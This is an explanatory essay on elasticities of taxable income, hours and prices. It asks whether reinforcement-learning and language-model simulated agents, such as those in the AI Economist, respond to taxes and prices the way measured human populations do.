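# Do simulated workers and shoppers respond to taxes, wages and prices as real people do?

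## Elasticities, policy rates and simulated populations

Taxes, benefits and prices change how people behave, and whoever sets them has to estimate by how much. A higher income tax takes more of each dollar earned but gives people a reason to earn or report less, and a higher price brings in more per unit but drives some buyers away. Economists express the strength of these reactions as elasticities, which they estimate from tax returns, surveys and sales records. In recent years, computer scientists have built AI systems that choose tax rates and similar policy parameters. They test these systems on simulated populations because nobody can try thousands of tax schedules on a real country. The planner, the part of the system that sets the policy, recommends a rate that depends on how strongly the simulated people react.

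Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, simulated four workers who gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins in a small game world. The researchers set a flat tax, let the workers adapt to it, recorded total income, and repeated this at other rates. Total income rose by about 0.87 per cent for every one per cent increase in the share of income the workers kept. Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, take 0.25 as a mid-range estimate of the corresponding figure for high earners in the United States.

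The gap matters a good deal once a planner acts on it. If a flat tax rises from 20% to 50%, an economy with a response of 0.87 loses about a third of its income, and one with a response of 0.25 loses about 11%. A planner that wanted as much revenue as possible would stop at 53% after watching the simulated workers. For people who respond at 0.25 it should have gone to 80%, and by stopping early it would collect about 17% less than it could. (The planner that Zheng and colleagues trained pursued broader goals than revenue, and they warn against applying their results to any real economy.)

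### What the elasticities measure

An elasticity is the percentage change in a behaviour when the incentive behind it changes by one per cent. For income taxes, the incentive is the net-of-tax rate, the share of an extra dollar that a person keeps, or one minus the marginal tax rate. Raising the marginal tax rate from 22% to 27% lowers the net-of-tax rate from 78% to 73%, a cut of 6.4%. The same five-point rise cuts the net-of-tax rate proportionally more when taxes are already high. For example, a rise from 70% to 75% cuts it by 16.7%.

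The elasticity of taxable income, or ETI, is the percentage change in reported income for a one per cent change in the net-of-tax rate. An engineer who earns $95,000 and whose tax rate rises from 22% to 27% would report 1.6% less income (about $1,500) if her ETI is 0.25, and 5.6% less (about $5,300) if it is 0.87.

People may respond to a tax increase by working fewer hours, but they may also lower their reported income by choosing another career, taking pay in untaxed forms, shifting income into another year or evading tax. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, say the elasticity of taxable income (ETI) is appealing because it covers all of these responses. Stantcheva (2022) adds in lecture slides that tax returns record taxable income precisely, which is a practical advantage. But this breadth can make the ETI misleading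 about revenue. Diamond and Saez point to the surge of American executives exercising stock options in 1992, just before the top tax rate rose. Such a response moves revenue from one year to another, but in a one-year elasticity it looks like lost revenue. A simulated worker who can only choose hours cannot shift income this way, so its elasticity and a human ETI measure somewhat different things.

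Labour economists often look only at hours. If a permanent 10% raise leads someone to work 41 hours a week instead of 40, the hours elasticity is 0.25. A permanent raise also makes people richer, and they may take part of the gain as free time. The Frisch elasticity excludes this effect by measuring how hours respond to a temporary wage change, holding the marginal value of money fixed. For example, a single week of 10% higher pay at a warehouse hardly changes the staff's lifetime finances, so if they work 5% more hours that week, their Frisch elasticity is 0.5.

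Both of these concern the intensive margin, which is how much people work. The extensive margin is whether they work at all. Suppose 600 of 1,000 single parents have jobs, and a subsidy raises the gain from working by 10%. If 30 more of them take jobs, employment rises by 5%, which gives an extensive elasticity of 0.5. If those who already had jobs go from 30 hours to 30.6, their intensive elasticity is 0.2. Diamond and Saez argue that low earners respond mainly by entering or leaving work, and they base their case for subsidising low earnings on this. A simulation that gives every worker a job omits that response.

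For purchases, the usual measure is the own-price elasticity, the percentage change in sales of a product for a 1% change in its price. If a carton of juice goes up 10%, from $2.00 to $2.20, and weekly sales fall 15%, from 100 cartons to 85, the elasticity is 1.5. (Strictly, it is minus 1.5 because sales fall when the price rises, but positive numbers are easier to compare.) Shoppers, too, have two margins. Some of the drop in sales comes from households that bought one carton instead of two, and some from households that bought none.

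### From an elasticity to a tax rate

The flat tax that raises the most revenue follows from the ETI in a few lines. Let t be the tax rate, e the ETI, and z₀ the total income people would report if there were no tax. With a constant elasticity, reported income at rate t is z₀(1 − t)^e, and revenue is the rate times that income:

R = z₀ · t(1 − t)^e

At t = 0 the government takes nothing, and at t = 1 nobody has a reason to report anything, so revenue peaks somewhere between. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

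1/t − e/(1 − t) = 0

so that 1 − t = et, and therefore

t* = 1/(1 + e)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives a rate of 80%, 0.5 gives 67% and 1 gives 50%. The rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy, z₀, so a planner could be wrong about how much people earn and still find the right flat rate, as long as it was right about how they respond to taxes.

Most countries tax in brackets, and for the top bracket the calculation needs one more number. Saez and colleagues derive the rate by imagining a very small increase in it. Suppose the bracket starts at a threshold z̄ and the people in it earn z_m on average. If nobody reacted, each would pay the extra rate on the part of income above the threshold, z_m − z̄. But they do react, and their whole income shrinks in proportion to e, including the part that the extra rate never touched. Revenue peaks where the two effects cancel, at

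τ* = 1/(1 + ae), where a = z_m/(z_m − z̄)

The number a describes the upper tail of the income distribution. When very large incomes are common, the average income in the top bracket is far above the threshold, a is small, and the best top rate is high. Diamond and Saez put the threshold for the top one per cent of American taxpayers at about $400,000 and their average income at about $1.2 million, so a is 1.5. With e = 0.25, the best top rate is 73%. Saez and colleagues use a = 1.6 and a larger elasticity of 0.5, and get 55.6%. If the bracket starts at zero, a equals 1 and the formula reduces to the flat-rate formula.

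The general formula in Saez (2000), *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, allows for goals other than raising revenue. If a government raises the marginal rate only on income between $80,000 and $81,000, people inside that band have less reason to earn more. People above it pay a little extra tax but keep as much of their next dollar as before. The higher rate is therefore more attractive when few people are in the band and many are above it, and less attractive the more elastic the incomes of people in the band are.

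Saez also includes welfare weights, which state how much the government values one more dollar in the hands of a person at each income. Taking a dollar from someone counts as a full dollar of gain if their weight is zero, but only half a dollar if it is 0.5. The full formula also includes income effects, the tendency of people to work more when a tax makes them poorer, though many applications leave them out. The weights make little difference at the very top, where Diamond and Saez calculate that a weight of 0.04 on the richest one per cent lowers their best tax rate by about one percentage point, but they matter more at lower incomes. Zheng and colleagues weight each worker by the inverse of income, as does *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose planner is a language model. When the people who pay have positive weights, a planner sets the rate below the revenue-maximising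 one, and the size of the gap still depends on e.

In a one-step version of their simulation, where each worker chooses a number of hours once and nobody trades, Zheng and colleagues' trained planner arrived at nearly the same tax schedule as Saez's formula. The case for simulating a more complex economy rests on objections to the formula's assumptions. Karten and colleagues object that the elasticity shifts when tax rates change, so a rate computed from the earlier elasticity is out of date once the government adopts it. Zheng and colleagues object that the formula treats each person's response as independent of everyone else's. In their trading economy, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led that builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the workers who sold them. Both objections are fair, but addressing them makes the planner depend more on the simulated people.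 It takes the whole pattern of responses from them, while the formula needs only one number, which economists can check.

### Two ways to make a simulated person

A reinforcement-learning worker has a utility function, a formula its designers wrote to score how well off it is. In the trading economy of Zheng and colleagues, coins raise the score, though each additional coin adds a little less, and effort lowers it. Moving or gathering takes 0.21 units of effort, a trade 0.05 and building a house 2.1. A neural network uses the worker's surroundings, inventory and skill, along with market prices and tax rates, to assign a probability to each of 50 possible actions. At first the actions are close to random. After every step the program computes the change in utility, and training makes the actions that led to gains more likely. The workers train for a billion steps with taxes in place, without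 any data on how real people behave, and learn to score highly under whatever tax they face.

How strongly such a worker responds depends on what the designers wrote, and in the one-step economy one can read the answer off directly. There a worker's utility is after-tax income minus a constant c times hours to the power 3.5. The best choice of hours, l, is the point where the pay kept from one more hour equals the added discomfort of that hour:

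(1 − t) × skill = 3.5c · l^2.5

Hours therefore vary with the net-of-tax rate to the power 1/2.5, which gives every worker an elasticity of 0.4. An exponent of 2 would have given an elasticity of 1, and an exponent of 6 an elasticity of 0.2, so the choice of exponent determined the response before any training. In the trading economy, the elasticity of 0.87 resulted from the combination of the utility function, effort costs, map and trading rules, and the designers could find it only by running the simulation and measuring it.

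A language-model agent is a simulated person whose decisions come from a language model, a neural network trained to continue text and then trained further to respond to requests. A researcher writes a prompt describing a person and a situation, and takes the model's continuation as that person's decision. In *What can LLMs tell us about the ETI?*, DeBacker and Ghenis (2026) describe the engineer with $95,000 as a 35-year-old, single and without dependents. They tell the model that a new law will raise her marginal rate from 22% to 27%, and ask what her taxable income will be next year. The model picks one of five answers, from a drop of 10% or more to a rise of 10% or more. DeBacker and Ghenis assign each answer a typical size, such as a 6% drop for "somewhat lower", and divide by the change in the net-of-tax rate to get an ETI. They don't write a utility function for the engineer or simulate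 the consequences of her choice. Her answer reflects patterns in the model's training text, along with whatever the later training added.

Some systems mix the two methods. Karten and colleagues give each of up to a hundred language-model workers a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old founder of a technology company who works over 60 hours a week and resents high taxes. They also give each worker a utility function much like those above and report the score to the worker after every choice of hours. In one example from the prompts, they tell the worker that cutting hours lowered its utility and that it should therefore work more. In one version, the model also judges whether the person is satisfied with the tax system, and a dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility. The response to a tax in this system thus comes partly from a formula and partly from the model's judgment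 of how an entrepreneur or a teacher feels about taxes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a given elasticity.

### Homo silicus

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, revised 2026), Horton, Filippas and Manning call a person simulated by a language model *homo silicus*, after *homo economicus*, the rational and consistent decision-maker of economic theory. Economists give *homo economicus* a budget, information and preferences, put him in a situation, and deduce what he does. Horton and colleagues claim that economists can use a language model the same way, but find out what it does by running it.

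Horton and colleagues give two reasons to expect the results to bear on real people. Developers have designed these models to respond to prompts much as a person would, and the training text is full of people discussing what to buy, how to bargain, how many hours to work and what to do when prices go up. The text also includes most published social science. This may help a model predict behaviour, but a model may also reproduce the result of a famous experiment because it has memorised the paper, and then do badly in a situation that no paper describes. Horton and colleagues accept that findings from *homo silicus* need to be confirmed with human data. They see the method as closer to theory than to measurement, a cheap way to explore a question and plan a real experiment. A planner that sets a tax from simulated answers alone relies on the method for considerably more than that.

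In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, and about 82% called it unfair. Horton and colleagues put the same question to agents built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, using prompts that gave them political views ranging from socialist to libertarian. The left-leaning agents always agreed with the human majority. The researchers also tried rises to $16, $40 and $100, and the agents generally judged the larger ones less fair. That pattern is sensible, but the human survey covered only the rise to $20, so it can confirm the agents' verdict at that price but cannot show whether their disapproval grows too fast or too slowly as the price goes up.

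### Levels and responses

The same problem affects simulated workers. Karten and colleagues draw their workers' skills from a distribution fitted to American survey data, and when everyone works 40 hours a week, the simulated incomes closely match real ones from the lowest to the highest. Zheng and colleagues set workers' skills and dislike of effort so that incomes would roughly resemble the American distribution of 2018. Both comparisons test whether income levels look right under one set of conditions. They would give the same result whether workers barely respond to a tax or stop working at the first increase.

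Two simulated populations could both match a real population that earns $100 per head under a flat 30% tax, even if one has an elasticity of 0.1 and the other an elasticity of 1. Both would pay $30 per head in tax, so comparing incomes or revenue at that rate would not distinguish them. If the tax doubled to 60%, the first would still earn about $95 per head and pay $57, while the second would earn $57 and pay $34. A planner seeking the most revenue would raise the rate to 91% based on the first population, but only to 50% based on the second.

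The economist Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that relationships found in past data may no longer hold when policy changes, because people adjust to the new rules. Zheng and colleagues say their framework avoids this criticism by design, since its simulated workers learn anew under each tax. Those workers do re-optimise, but whether real people would do so in the same way depends on whether they have the same utility function, which cannot be established by training the simulated workers.

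A simulation can have a problem even when its average response is correct. In the engineer's case, an answer of "about the same" converts to an ETI of zero, "somewhat lower" to 0.94 and "much lower" to 2.3. None of the five answers yields 0.25, so an average near that value has to come from many agents who do nothing and a few who react strongly. Real taxpayers may well be divided in the same way. But a larger reform could prompt some of those who ignored a small one to respond, and the average from the small reform would then be a poor guide to the larger one.

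The human response to taxes also varies, so a simulation cannot copy it as a fixed trait. Dufour, Michaud and Smart (2026), in *Salience and the Elasticity of Taxable Income*, studied changes in top tax rates and found that people with higher incomes responded more. They attribute the difference to how noticeable the reforms were, since a top-rate change has a larger effect on a very rich person's total tax bill, and find no sign that the rich are more willing to trade income for other things. A real taxpayer has to notice a reform before reacting to it, whereas the simulated engineer reads about hers in the prompt, a line or two before the question.

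## How strongly real people respond to taxes, wages and prices

### Taxable income after a reform

To measure how people respond to an incentive, economists look for one that changed for some people but not for others, often because of a tax reform. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top American income tax rate from 50% to 28%, so the highest earners went from keeping 50 cents of an extra dollar to 72 cents, a rise of 44%. If their reported incomes had then grown 11 percentage points more than those of people whose rates stayed the same, the elasticity of taxable income (ETI) would have been 11 divided by 44, or 0.25.

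In 1995 the economist Martin Feldstein made a comparison of this kind and estimated elasticities between 1 and 3. Saez and colleagues note that his top group contained only 57 tax returns, and that later researchers with more data found much smaller responses. Top incomes in the 1980s were also growing faster than other incomes for reasons unrelated to tax, and a simple comparison includes all of that extra growth in the estimated effect of the tax cut. Another difficulty is that people who have an unusually good year tend to earn less the next year, whatever happens to tax rates. And in a progressive system, a pay rise can itself push someone into a higher bracket. Most researchers deal with this last problem by calculating the rate each person would have faced after the reform if their income had not changed, and using only the part of the rate change that comes from the reform.

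Jonathan Gruber and Emmanuel Saez (2002) applied this method to American tax returns from 1979 to 1990, comparing each taxpayer's income with the same person's income three years later. They estimated an elasticity of 0.40 (standard error 0.144) for taxable income and 0.12 (standard error 0.106) for broad income, which is income before deductions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.68 for taxable income and from about -0.09 to 0.33 for broad income.

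Saez and colleagues conclude that the best available estimates of the elasticity of taxable income (ETI) range from 0.12 to 0.40, with a midpoint of about 0.25. This range reflects their judgement about which studies to trust. The confidence interval around Gruber and Saez's estimate is twice as wide as this range.

Neisser (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, pooled 1,720 estimates of this elasticity (the ETI) from 61 studies. The estimates average 0.40 for income after deductions and 0.29 for income before deductions. She then calculated what a typical study would find with a three-year comparison and the usual correction for bracket changes. The ETI is about 0.45 if the study adjusts only for each taxpayer's starting income, 0.07 if it also separates lasting differences in income from temporary ones, and 0.89 under another common design. In the flat-tax formula, the revenue-maximising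 rate would be 93% with an ETI of 0.07 and 53% with an ETI of 0.89. Neisser says it remains unclear which adjustment for income is right.

A few taxpayers can also change the estimate a lot. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Elasticity of Taxable Income*, Giertz found that dropping the 100 most influential observations, 0.2% of his sample, lowered his estimate for the 1980s, which was 0.37 with them included. His estimate for the 1990s was about half that for the 1980s.

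Researchers' choices about what to report add to the uncertainty. Neisser found that published results bunch around the usual thresholds of statistical significance, and that estimates cluster between 0 and Gruber and Saez's well-known estimate of 0.4. This selective reporting raises the published average for income before deductions. For income after deductions, it pushes the average both up and down, and the downward effect appears stronger, so simply lowering the average would not correct for it. In a summary for the website Austaxpolicy, Neisser suggests that researchers give a range of estimates instead of a single number.

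### Deductions, avoidance and enforcement

The difference between 0.40 and 0.12 in Gruber and Saez's results suggests that much of the response to a tax comes through deductions. The elasticity was 0.65 among people who listed deductions such as mortgage interest and charitable gifts (known as itemising). They found no significant response among people who did not itemise.

Wojciech Kopczuk (2005) estimated how the elasticity of taxable income (ETI) varies with the share of income that people can deduct. Saez and colleagues report his estimates, in which the ETI is 0.12 for a person with nothing to deduct and rises by about 0.01 for each additional per cent of income that is deductible. Someone who can deduct 30% of their income would therefore have an ETI of about 0.44. The 1986 reform removed many deductions, and Kopczuk estimated that this alone would have lowered the average ETI from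 0.25 to 0.20.

The response at the very top has varied even more. Tax cuts in the mid-1960s let the richest 0.01% of Americans keep 75% more of each extra dollar of income, yet their share of national income stayed flat. That share jumped after the smaller tax cut of 1986. About a third of the jump came from S-corporations, businesses whose profits appear on the owner's personal tax return, and much of that income had previously appeared on corporate returns. Saez and colleagues find no compelling evidence that top earners worked or produced more. Robert Moffitt and Mark Wilhelm (2000) used surveys from 1983 and 1989 and found that high-income people reported no increase in hours worked.

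Enforcement matters too. Neisser found lower before-deduction elasticities in countries that raise more of their revenue from taxes where employers or banks report the amounts, and higher ones in countries with more self-employed workers. These are correlations across countries that differ in many other ways, but they make sense because employees can't easily under-report a salary that their employer has already reported.

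A government can therefore lower the ETI by closing deductions or enforcing the law better, and Saez and colleagues argue that this is a better response to a large ETI than cutting tax rates. Because the ETI depends on deductions and enforcement, an estimate from one tax system may be wrong for another. If simulated workers have no deductions to claim and no way to hide income, the before-deduction elasticity is the fairer human figure to compare them with.

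### Bunching at thresholds

Economists can also estimate an elasticity from a single year of tax returns. Suppose the marginal tax rate rises from 20% to 30% on income above $50,000, which economists call a kink. Some people who would have earned slightly more than $50,000 stop there because the last few hundred dollars are no longer worth the effort. People who would have earned far more also cut back, but they stay above the threshold. Taxpayers therefore bunch at $50,000, and more of them do so when the elasticity is higher.

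Let z* be the threshold and Δz the distance above it from which the last buncher came. That person's income fell by roughly Δz/z* because the net-of-tax rate fell from 1 − t₁ to 1 − t₂, so

e ≈ (Δz/z*) / ln[(1 − t₁)/(1 − t₂)]

Economists can't observe Δz directly, but they can estimate it by counting the people in the pile. Suppose a smooth curve fitted to the incomes on either side of the threshold predicts one taxpayer per dollar of income near it, and 1,700 more people report $50,000 than the curve predicts. Those extra people would otherwise have filled the next $1,700 of income, so Δz is $1,700, or 3.4% of the threshold. Dividing 3.4% by the logarithm in the formula, 0.134, gives an elasticity of about 0.25.

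The bunching method avoids the problem of separating tax effects from income trends, but it relies on the curve being right and measures only people near the threshold. Neisser left bunching estimates out of her averages because she considers them conceptually different from estimates based on reforms. In the United States, Saez found little bunching at most kinks, much less than the standard model predicts. Either people barely care about the change in rates or they don't know where the threshold is, and researchers can't tell which from the amount of bunching.

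Raj Chetty and colleagues used Danish tax records to compare large and small kinks in the tax schedule. They found disproportionately more bunching at the large kinks, so the same population appeared more elastic when more money was at stake. If preferences alone determined the response, the estimated elasticity would have been about the same at both. Bunching was strongest among second earners and especially the self-employed, who tend to have more control over their hours.

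### Optimisation frictions

A notch is a harsher threshold, since crossing it raises the tax on a person's whole income. DeBacker and Ghenis describe a 2024 laboratory experiment in which people chose how much to work under a 25% tax that rose to 50% on all their earnings if they worked more than 20 hours. At $20 an hour, someone who worked 20 hours kept $300, and someone who worked 25 hours kept only $250. Someone who worked 30 hours, the most anyone could, also kept $300.

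Most people in the experiment saw this. Between 78% and 88% worked less than 20 hours under the notch, compared with 46% to 54% under flat taxes, so at most 22% worked hours that added nothing to their income or reduced it. Some people who worked less than 20 hours had no choice, because the experimenters varied the hours available from 14 to 30. Moving from the notched tax to a flat one raised work by 8.3%. Even under flat taxes, people worked only 85% to 93% of their available hours.

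Many more people stay on the wrong side of notches outside the laboratory. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem (2013) studied Pakistan's income tax, where crossing a threshold raised the rate on a person's entire income. People in a range just above each threshold could therefore take home more by earning less. Incomes bunched sharply below the thresholds, but most taxpayers in these ranges did not reduce their incomes to get below them.

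No ordinary preference explains staying in the losing range, so Kleven and Waseem used the share of people who remained there to measure optimisation frictions. If 60% of people in that range are stuck, for example, the observed bunching comes from the other 40%, and it would be two and a half times as large without frictions. Even after this correction, they estimated modest underlying elasticities. A notch is such a strong incentive that even people who respond little to ordinary tax changes will move to avoid it if they can.

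People fail to adjust their income to taxes for ordinary reasons. An employer may offer only 40-hour contracts, or a shopkeeper may not know her annual income until the year is over. Many people never look up the tax thresholds. Adjusting to an ordinary tax change may also not be worth the trouble. The engineer from the earlier example, who now keeps 73 cents of an extra dollar instead of 78, should report about $1,500 less if her elasticity is 0.25. She values the effort of earning each of those dollars at between 73 and 78 cents, so if she carries on as before, she loses an average of about 2.5 cents on each, or $38 a year. If her rate rose by ten points instead, she would want to cut about $3,200 and would lose an average of 5 cents on each dollar, or $160 a year, if she didn't, so doubling the tax change roughly quadruples her loss from ignoring it.

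Chetty (2012), in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, used this reasoning to set upper and lower limits on the elasticity people would show without frictions. He found that ignoring the tax changes in most studies of working hours would cost people less than 1% of their earnings, so an observed response near zero is compatible with a fairly large underlying one. After pooling the studies and allowing for frictions, he estimated elasticities of 0.33 for hours and 0.25 for whether people work. Both estimates are for lasting changes in pay and exclude the effect of being richer. Frictions change the estimate for whether people work less, because much more money depends on having a job than on working slightly different hours.

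Frictions tend to make the short-run response smaller than the long-run one, because people need time to change jobs, renegotiate their hours and hear about the rules from colleagues. But the short-run response can be larger when people change the timing of their income, as they did with stock options in 1992. Americans also rushed to sell shares and other assets in 1986, because a higher tax on capital gains was due in 1987. Saez and colleagues believe there is no convincing estimate of the ETI over more than a few years, which is a serious gap for anyone designing a permanent tax.

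### Hours and jobs

A Frisch elasticity is harder to measure than an ETI because it requires a wage change that people know is temporary. Some studies follow taxi drivers, fishermen or bike messengers, whose earnings vary from day to day. Isabel Martinez and colleagues (2021) used Swiss tax holidays, which let people keep more of their pay for a limited time and took place in different years in different cantons. They estimated a Frisch elasticity of only 0.025 for total hours.

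Most published figures are much larger. In *Intertemporal Substitution in Labor Supply*, Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues (2024) collected 709 estimates of the elasticity for how much people work and 762 for whether they work, and found an average of about 0.5 for each. They attribute much of that average to publication bias. If the true elasticity is small, noisy studies will sometimes produce negative estimates and sometimes large positive ones. A negative estimate makes no economic sense, so researchers may assume something went wrong and leave it out, but publish a large positive estimate that is just as wrong.

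Elminejad and colleagues found that estimates rise with their standard errors, which would not happen if researchers reported all their results. To correct for this, they fitted a line to the pattern and extended it to a standard error of zero. They also put more weight on studies where something outside the workers' control changed their pay. In a boom, for example, more people have jobs partly because employers are hiring, and researchers who ignore this will mistake extra vacancies for a greater willingness to work.

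After these corrections, the elasticity is about 0.2 for hours (95% interval −0.03 to 0.52) and almost zero for employment (−0.24 to 0.30). Both intervals are wide. Elminejad and colleagues recommend 0.25 for the two margins together, and 0.3 to 0.4 for women and for workers near retirement. The US Congressional Budget Office uses 0.4 in its model, which is within the uncertainty. These figures describe what people do when they face frictions, so their underlying willingness to shift work between periods may be greater.

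The small employment figure may be consistent with Diamond and Saez's view that low earners respond mainly by taking or leaving jobs. It measures the response to a temporary wage change, which gives people little reason to find work and arrange childcare, only to give the job up again. A permanent subsidy may make the effort worthwhile. The figure is also an average that includes many prime-age men, who rarely leave work over a change in pay. For a lasting benefit aimed at single parents, Chetty's 0.25 is a better starting point, and evidence on single parents specifically would be better still.

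Economists who model whole economies have often assumed much stronger responses. Chetty, Guren and colleagues (2011), in *Are Micro and Macro Labor Supply Elasticities Consistent?*, found that studies of individuals and comparisons between countries give roughly similar estimates of the response to permanent changes. For temporary changes, the estimates from individuals are about a tenth of the size required for the models to explain how total hours rise and fall over the business cycle. A simulation tuned to reproduce booms and recessions could therefore have workers who respond far too strongly to a temporary tax cut.

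### One brand or the whole shelf

Researchers can usually measure how shoppers respond to prices from shops' sales records. Tammo Bijmolt and colleagues (2005) gathered 1,851 estimates for individual brands and found an average own-price elasticity of 2.62. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) compares simulated shoppers with this average and with an elasticity of 0.70 for items sold at Walmart. The first figure is almost four times the second, so a simulated shopper whose elasticity falls between them might not respond much like the customers behind either one.

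The average elasticity of 2.62 applies when one brand changes its price and its competitors don't. Suppose a shop sells 100 bottles a week of each of four colas. If one cola goes up in price by 10%, it might lose 26 sales, with 18 buyers switching to the other three colas and 8 buying no cola. If a tax raises all four prices by 10%, those 18 buyers have no cheaper cola to switch to. Each brand then loses only 8 sales, so the elasticity for the category is 0.8.

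Estimates for food categories are mostly in this lower range. Tatiana Andreyeva and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Food Prices on Consumption*, reviewed American studies and found average elasticities from 0.27 to 0.81 across types of food and drink, with soft drinks near the top. A city that used the brand figure to plan a soft drink tax would expect consumption to fall about three times as much as it really would. In the cola example, with bottles at $2 and the tax adding 20 cents, the city would forecast $59 of weekly tax revenue from the shop and collect about $74.

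The right elasticity also depends on which products and places the tax leaves out. A tax on sugary drinks alone lets people switch to diet versions, so sales of the taxed drinks fall by more than they would under a tax on all soft drinks. If only one city has the tax, some residents will shop elsewhere, so sales in the city will fall by more than residents' consumption.

During a temporary discount, shoppers may buy three bottles and then none for the next two weeks, which looks like a strong response to price but is mostly a change in timing. Shops often advertise discounts too, and Kim and colleagues cite data from two American retailers in which a display increased purchases by 37% to 54%. An analyst who attributes the whole increase in purchases to the lower price will overestimate how much people would cut back under a permanent tax.

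### Stated and observed behaviour

The ETI estimates above come from what people did. Researchers can also ask people what they would do if a tax or price changed, and comparisons with simulated people use both kinds of evidence. The two can differ substantially. People learn about the reform from the survey question, as the simulated engineer did from its prompt, while many real taxpayers don't react to a reform because they aren't paying attention to it. Saying that you would work less is also easier than arranging it with an employer. On the other hand, someone answering a survey may not think of the deductions that an accountant would suggest after a real reform. Researchers have no fixed factor for converting between what people say they would do and what they actually do.

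DeBacker and Ghenis compare a model's answers to a hypothetical question with elasticities from actual reforms. They acknowledge that their survey has no equivalent of the comparison between differently taxed groups that makes the reform studies credible. A match between the two averages is encouraging, but comparing the model's answers with human answers to the same question would test more directly whether it imitates survey respondents. The reform estimates are the better standard if the goal is to predict tax revenue.

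Laboratory experiments such as the one with the notch record real choices, but the stakes are small and participants can see the rules clearly. In surveys of past behaviour, people misremember their hours and wages. Elminejad and colleagues warn that errors in measured wages can make an elasticity look smaller than it is, although they found no sign of a large effect. Purchase records avoid faulty memory, but Kim and colleagues say researchers have rarely used them to check simulated respondents.

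The ranges below mix confidence intervals, averages and expert judgement, so their widths are not directly comparable.

| Benchmark | Human estimate | Method | Proper use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable income (ETI) | 0.12 to 0.40, midpoint 0.25; 0.07 to 0.89 across common study designs | Tax returns before and after reforms | Revenue from an income tax with similar deductions and enforcement |
| Income before deductions | 0.12 in Gruber and Saez; average of 0.29 across published estimates | Tax returns before and after reforms | Simulated workers who cannot claim deductions |
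| Bunching | Varies with the size of the threshold and with frictions | Excess taxpayers at a kink or notch | Behaviour near a threshold; measuring frictions |
| Hours, temporary pay change (Frisch) | About 0.2 after correction, interval −0.03 to 0.52; uncorrected average 0.5 | Short-lived changes in wages or taxes | Tax holidays and temporary wage changes |
| Employment, temporary pay change (Frisch) | Near zero after correction, interval −0.24 to 0.30; uncorrected average 0.5 | Short-lived changes in wages or taxes | Temporary work incentives |
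| Work, lasting pay change | 0.33 for hours, 0.25 for employment | Pooled studies, adjusted for frictions | Permanent reforms, once people have adjusted |
| Price of one brand | Average of 2.62 | Sales records | A shop or manufacturer changing one price |
| Price of a food or drink category | 0.27 to 0.81 | Studies of household and market demand | A tax or subsidy on the whole category |
| Stated response | No general range | Hypothetical survey questions | Checking simulated survey answers |

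## Workers trained by reinforcement learning

How strongly a reinforcement-learning worker responds to a tax depends on its utility function and the actions its simulated world allows. Zheng and colleagues published both for their system, the AI Economist, so readers can estimate by hand how its workers should respond and compare that with how they did.

### Training workers and planner together

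The AI Economist trains two neural networks at once. One controls the workers and is trained to raise each worker's own utility under the current taxes. The other, the planner, sets the taxes and is trained to raise a measure of social welfare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this method's instability to each side's problem changing as the other side learns. A worker that meets a 90% tax before it has learned to build houses may learn never to work, and the planner then learns from idle workers.

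Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties in stages. The workers first trained without taxes, and the cost of effort started low and rose gradually. When taxes began, the highest allowed rate was 10%, and this limit rose to 100% over the next 27 million steps. The planner at first chose its rates almost at random, so the workers had practice with many different rates before it began to look for good ones.

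The full game, Gather-Trade-Build, lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in multiples of five percent. It observes the workers' coins and materials and the market prices, but not the workers' skills. At the end of the year the program collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The workers differ mainly in how many coins they get for a house, and they learn to specialise. The least skilled gather wood and stone to sell, and the most skilled buy these materials and build houses.

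With four workers, the trained planner did 8% better than Saez's formula on a welfare measure that favours the poor, and 12% better on the product of equality and total income. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. These results depend on how the workers respond, which depends on choices the designers made before training.

### Reading the elasticity off the utility function

The one-step economy is the easier case. Its 100 workers earn hourly wages from 1.24 to 159.1, and all have an elasticity of 0.4, which follows from their effort exponent of 3.5. Nothing else in the model limits this response. With the published constants and no tax, the lowest-paid worker would choose about 14 hours and the highest-paid about 96, just below the limit of 100. An extra coin is worth the same to every worker, however rich, so nobody works more to make up for money lost to tax, and the response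 to a temporary tax is also 0.4. These workers therefore overreact moderately compared with the human estimates of 0.33 for a lasting change in pay and about 0.2 for a temporary one.

In Gather-Trade-Build the workers have a different utility function. If C is a worker's total coins after tax and L its total effort, then, leaving out a constant,

u = C^(1 − η)/(1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23

The number η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value as a worker gets richer. At 0.23 they lose it slowly, and a worker with ten times as many coins still values the next one 59% as much. Suppose a worker earns w coins per unit of effort and pays a flat tax t, so that C = (1 − t)wL. It stops working when one more unit of effort adds as much utility as it costs:

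[(1 − t)w]^(1 − η) · L^(−η) = 1

so that

L = [(1 − t)w]^((1 − η)/η)

The exponent, 0.77/0.23 or about 3.3, is the elasticity. A worker whose tax rose from zero to 50% would cut its effort by 90%. This figure is calculated from the published parameters, assuming that workers receive no rebates, don't trade and can work as much as they like. The same calculation gives an elasticity of 1 when η is 0.5 and zero when η is 1, so the designers could have produced almost any response by changing this one number.

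The calculated response to a temporary tax is even more extreme. Each unit of effort is as tiring as the last, however much a worker does in a year. If the tax were one point lower in the third year than in the others, a worker would have a reason to move all its work into that year. (Training slightly discounts later rewards, which works against postponing income.) Its Frisch elasticity, which measures this kind of response, has no upper limit. *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics* (2025) estimates the Frisch elasticity of New York taxi drivers at about 0.47 on weekends and 0.70 on weekdays.

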